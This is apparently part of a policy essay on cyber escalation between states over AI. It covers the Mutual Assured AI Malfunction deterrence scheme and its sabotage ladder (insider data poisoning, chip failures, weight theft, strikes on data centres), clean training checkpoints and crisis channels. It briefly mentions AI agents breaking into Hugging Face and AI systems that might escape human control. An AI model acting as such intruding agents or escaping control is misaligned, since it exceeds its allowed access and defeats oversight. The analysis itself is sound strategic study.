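This record is hard to apply to crises, mainly because most of it comes from quiet times. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* finds no basis in existing research for confidence that cyber operations would be safe in a crisis. An Institute for Defense Analyses paper similarly describes Jensen and Valeriano's claims as extrapolations, because no nuclear power has yet used cyber operations in a crisis with a nuclear-armed equal. Surveys of the public cannot supply the missing evidence, because people answering questions about Green and Purple have no secret briefings and no armed forces at risk.

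Beckerman (2022) urges scholars to move beyond "catastrophism" about the cybersecurity dilemma. The warning is fair, because scholars in the field have predicted disaster since the 1990s. Thirty years of restraint should lower our estimate of how often a discovered probe leads to war. But that record is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government thought a probe could decide a contest for lasting superiority.

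Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for restraint are a better test, because each may or may not hold for AI. Their point that attacks take a long time to prepare becomes weaker if AI agents can design one in hours. Their point that attacks have small effects becomes weaker as armed forces come to rely on AI, since disabling one widely used model could affect many weapons and offices at once. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* argues that escalation is most likely when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. Breaking into a model that helps run a country's air defences would fit that description, but breaking into a chatbot company might not.

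Attackers are usually reluctant to use an attack that will reveal a flaw, but they have less reason to save it if retraining will soon remove the flaw. The victim of AI sabotage may also have an obvious military response in striking its rival's data centres, which are large, fixed and visible from space. All four reasons for restraint are therefore weaker for AI in a crisis. They mostly hold in peacetime, when the usual response to a discovered probe of an AI company will probably resemble the response to Salt Typhoon, with public accusations, repairs and more spying.

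### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under the deterrence scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any AI project that might give its owner lasting dominance or escape human control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to spy on and easy to damage. They write that a state needs only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most companies.

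"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of possible attacks. A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders might tamper with training data or hackers might make chips fail more often. The victim might blame bad luck, because large training runs are unpredictable. If sabotage failed, the state could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that serve a data centre, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Burying the data centre would offer limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

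Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this arrangement would need maintenance. They want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only a verdict, so that states need not rely on spying alone and do not attack data centres that only run consumer services. They compare these measures to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence.

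The plan makes the cybersecurity dilemma worse in one respect. A state that wants to be able to sabotage a training run must get into its rival's systems early, as the Americans did in Iran for Nitro Zeus. If both sides have adopted MAIM, a target that finds a spy in its training cluster has good reason to suspect preparation for sabotage. The ladder lists the theft of model weights under covert sabotage, alongside attacks that degrade training, so copying a rival's weights would count as sabotage even if the government only wanted to inspect them.

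Critics such as Arnold doubt that states could see a rival's progress well enough for the threat to work. Timing is also a problem. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could overlook, and submarines that survive the attack make it pointless to strike first. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival's system is finished, on evidence from spies, using access that may disappear when the rival changes its systems. A state near the threshold has reason to hurry and hide, and its rival has reason to sabotage early, so their position is closer to that of Schelling's householder and burglar than to nuclear deterrence.

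Evidence on whether cyber threats deter attacks is mixed. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, ran a wargame called Tantalus in which players chose an action, heard any threats from others, and could then change their minds. This let the researchers see when a threat had stopped an attack, which is almost impossible to observe in real life. In 394 games with 1,090 players, cyber threats changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did. That is discouraging for MAIM, which depends mainly on cyber sabotage, with bombing held in reserve.

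Booth and Reddie also found that threats stopped planned cyber attacks as readily as planned conventional ones. Players seldom made such threats, apparently because they thought cyber attacks were inevitable. This finding weakens the case for MAIM, because a state with a leading AI project could use threats to deter sabotage. It is unclear whether the leader or its rivals would back down, and the standoff could escalate.

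Hendrycks and Khoja later defended deterrence largely by arguing that it is better than the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already rejected a voluntary pause, since nobody could verify it, and an American bid for monopoly, since China would not wait for it to succeed. The argument is persuasive as a prediction that governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, but it does not show that the resulting standoff would be stable. The best argument for stability is that mistakes would be survivable, because losing a training run to a mistaken attack is far less damaging than losing a city. However, governments will also be tempted to attack more often if the damage is lower.

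### Targets that rivals could agree to leave alone

Governments will not give up spying on AI, but they might agree to stay out of particular systems. The best candidates are the cooling controls and the fingerprint records, where an inspector would learn little. After such an agreement, an intrusion there would be even stronger evidence of a planned attack.

Nuclear command systems belong on the list too. In Jensen and Valeriano's survey, attacking them was the most common cyber option among the few Russians who chose to escalate. Only 24 people chose it, and the differences between options were not statistically significant, but even limited support for such an attack is worrying.

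Earlier rules of this kind have had limited success. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Volt Typhoon broke into such infrastructure a few years later. Since the hackers have not yet damaged anything, China could say that it has kept to the wording. A rule for AI would therefore have to forbid entering the listed systems as well as damaging them. Such a rule would also conflict with MAIM, whose targets include cooling systems.

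### Clean checkpoints

During a long training run, developers save copies of the model known as checkpoints. If a developer keeps some of them offline, with their fingerprints and a matching copy of the training data and code, it can return to a version from before a break-in. Suppose it stores a copy every week and discovers on day 70 that an intruder entered on day 60. The latest clean copy dates from between day 53 and day 60, so the developer loses 10 to 17 days of training instead of 70.

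This would reduce both kinds of escalation. A target that can undo tampering has less to fear from waiting, so it needs stronger evidence before retaliation makes sense. In the earlier probability example, halving the harm from an attack would raise the threshold for responding from 12.5 to 25 per cent. An attacker also gains less from a surprise attack that sets its victim back only two weeks.

To restore a clean checkpoint, the developer has to know when the intruder arrived, and restoring it does not remove any poison already in the data. If the intruder had entered on day 5, the developer would lose at least 65 days. Each stored checkpoint also gives spies another copy to steal. Governments that rely on MAIM would not welcome good checkpoints, because a rival that can recover in two weeks has little reason to fear sabotage.

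### Talking during an incident

Healey and Singh note that rivals have few direct ways to explain an attack that spread further than they intended. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which could fill part of this gap. Such a channel would be most useful after a break-in that no government had ordered. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 entered a Chinese company's systems, Beijing would have little reason to assume Washington was not responsible. A prompt call from American officials, with the agents' logs, might persuade it otherwise, partly because such an embarrassing admission would be easier to believe.

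The channel may well fail in a serious crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Healey and Jervis mention that Chinese leaders may have taken American briefings on cyber strategy as an attempt to intimidate them, although Washington meant the briefings as reassurance. Governments also lie about deliberate intrusions, so a true report of an accident may sound like the usual denial. A government that asks about a probe also reveals that it has detected the probe, and may reveal how.

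AI agents could also do a great deal of damage in the hours officials need to agree on what to say. The channel would be more useful in a crisis if the two governments had already used it for minor incidents, because each would have some record of whether the other's explanations had proved true.
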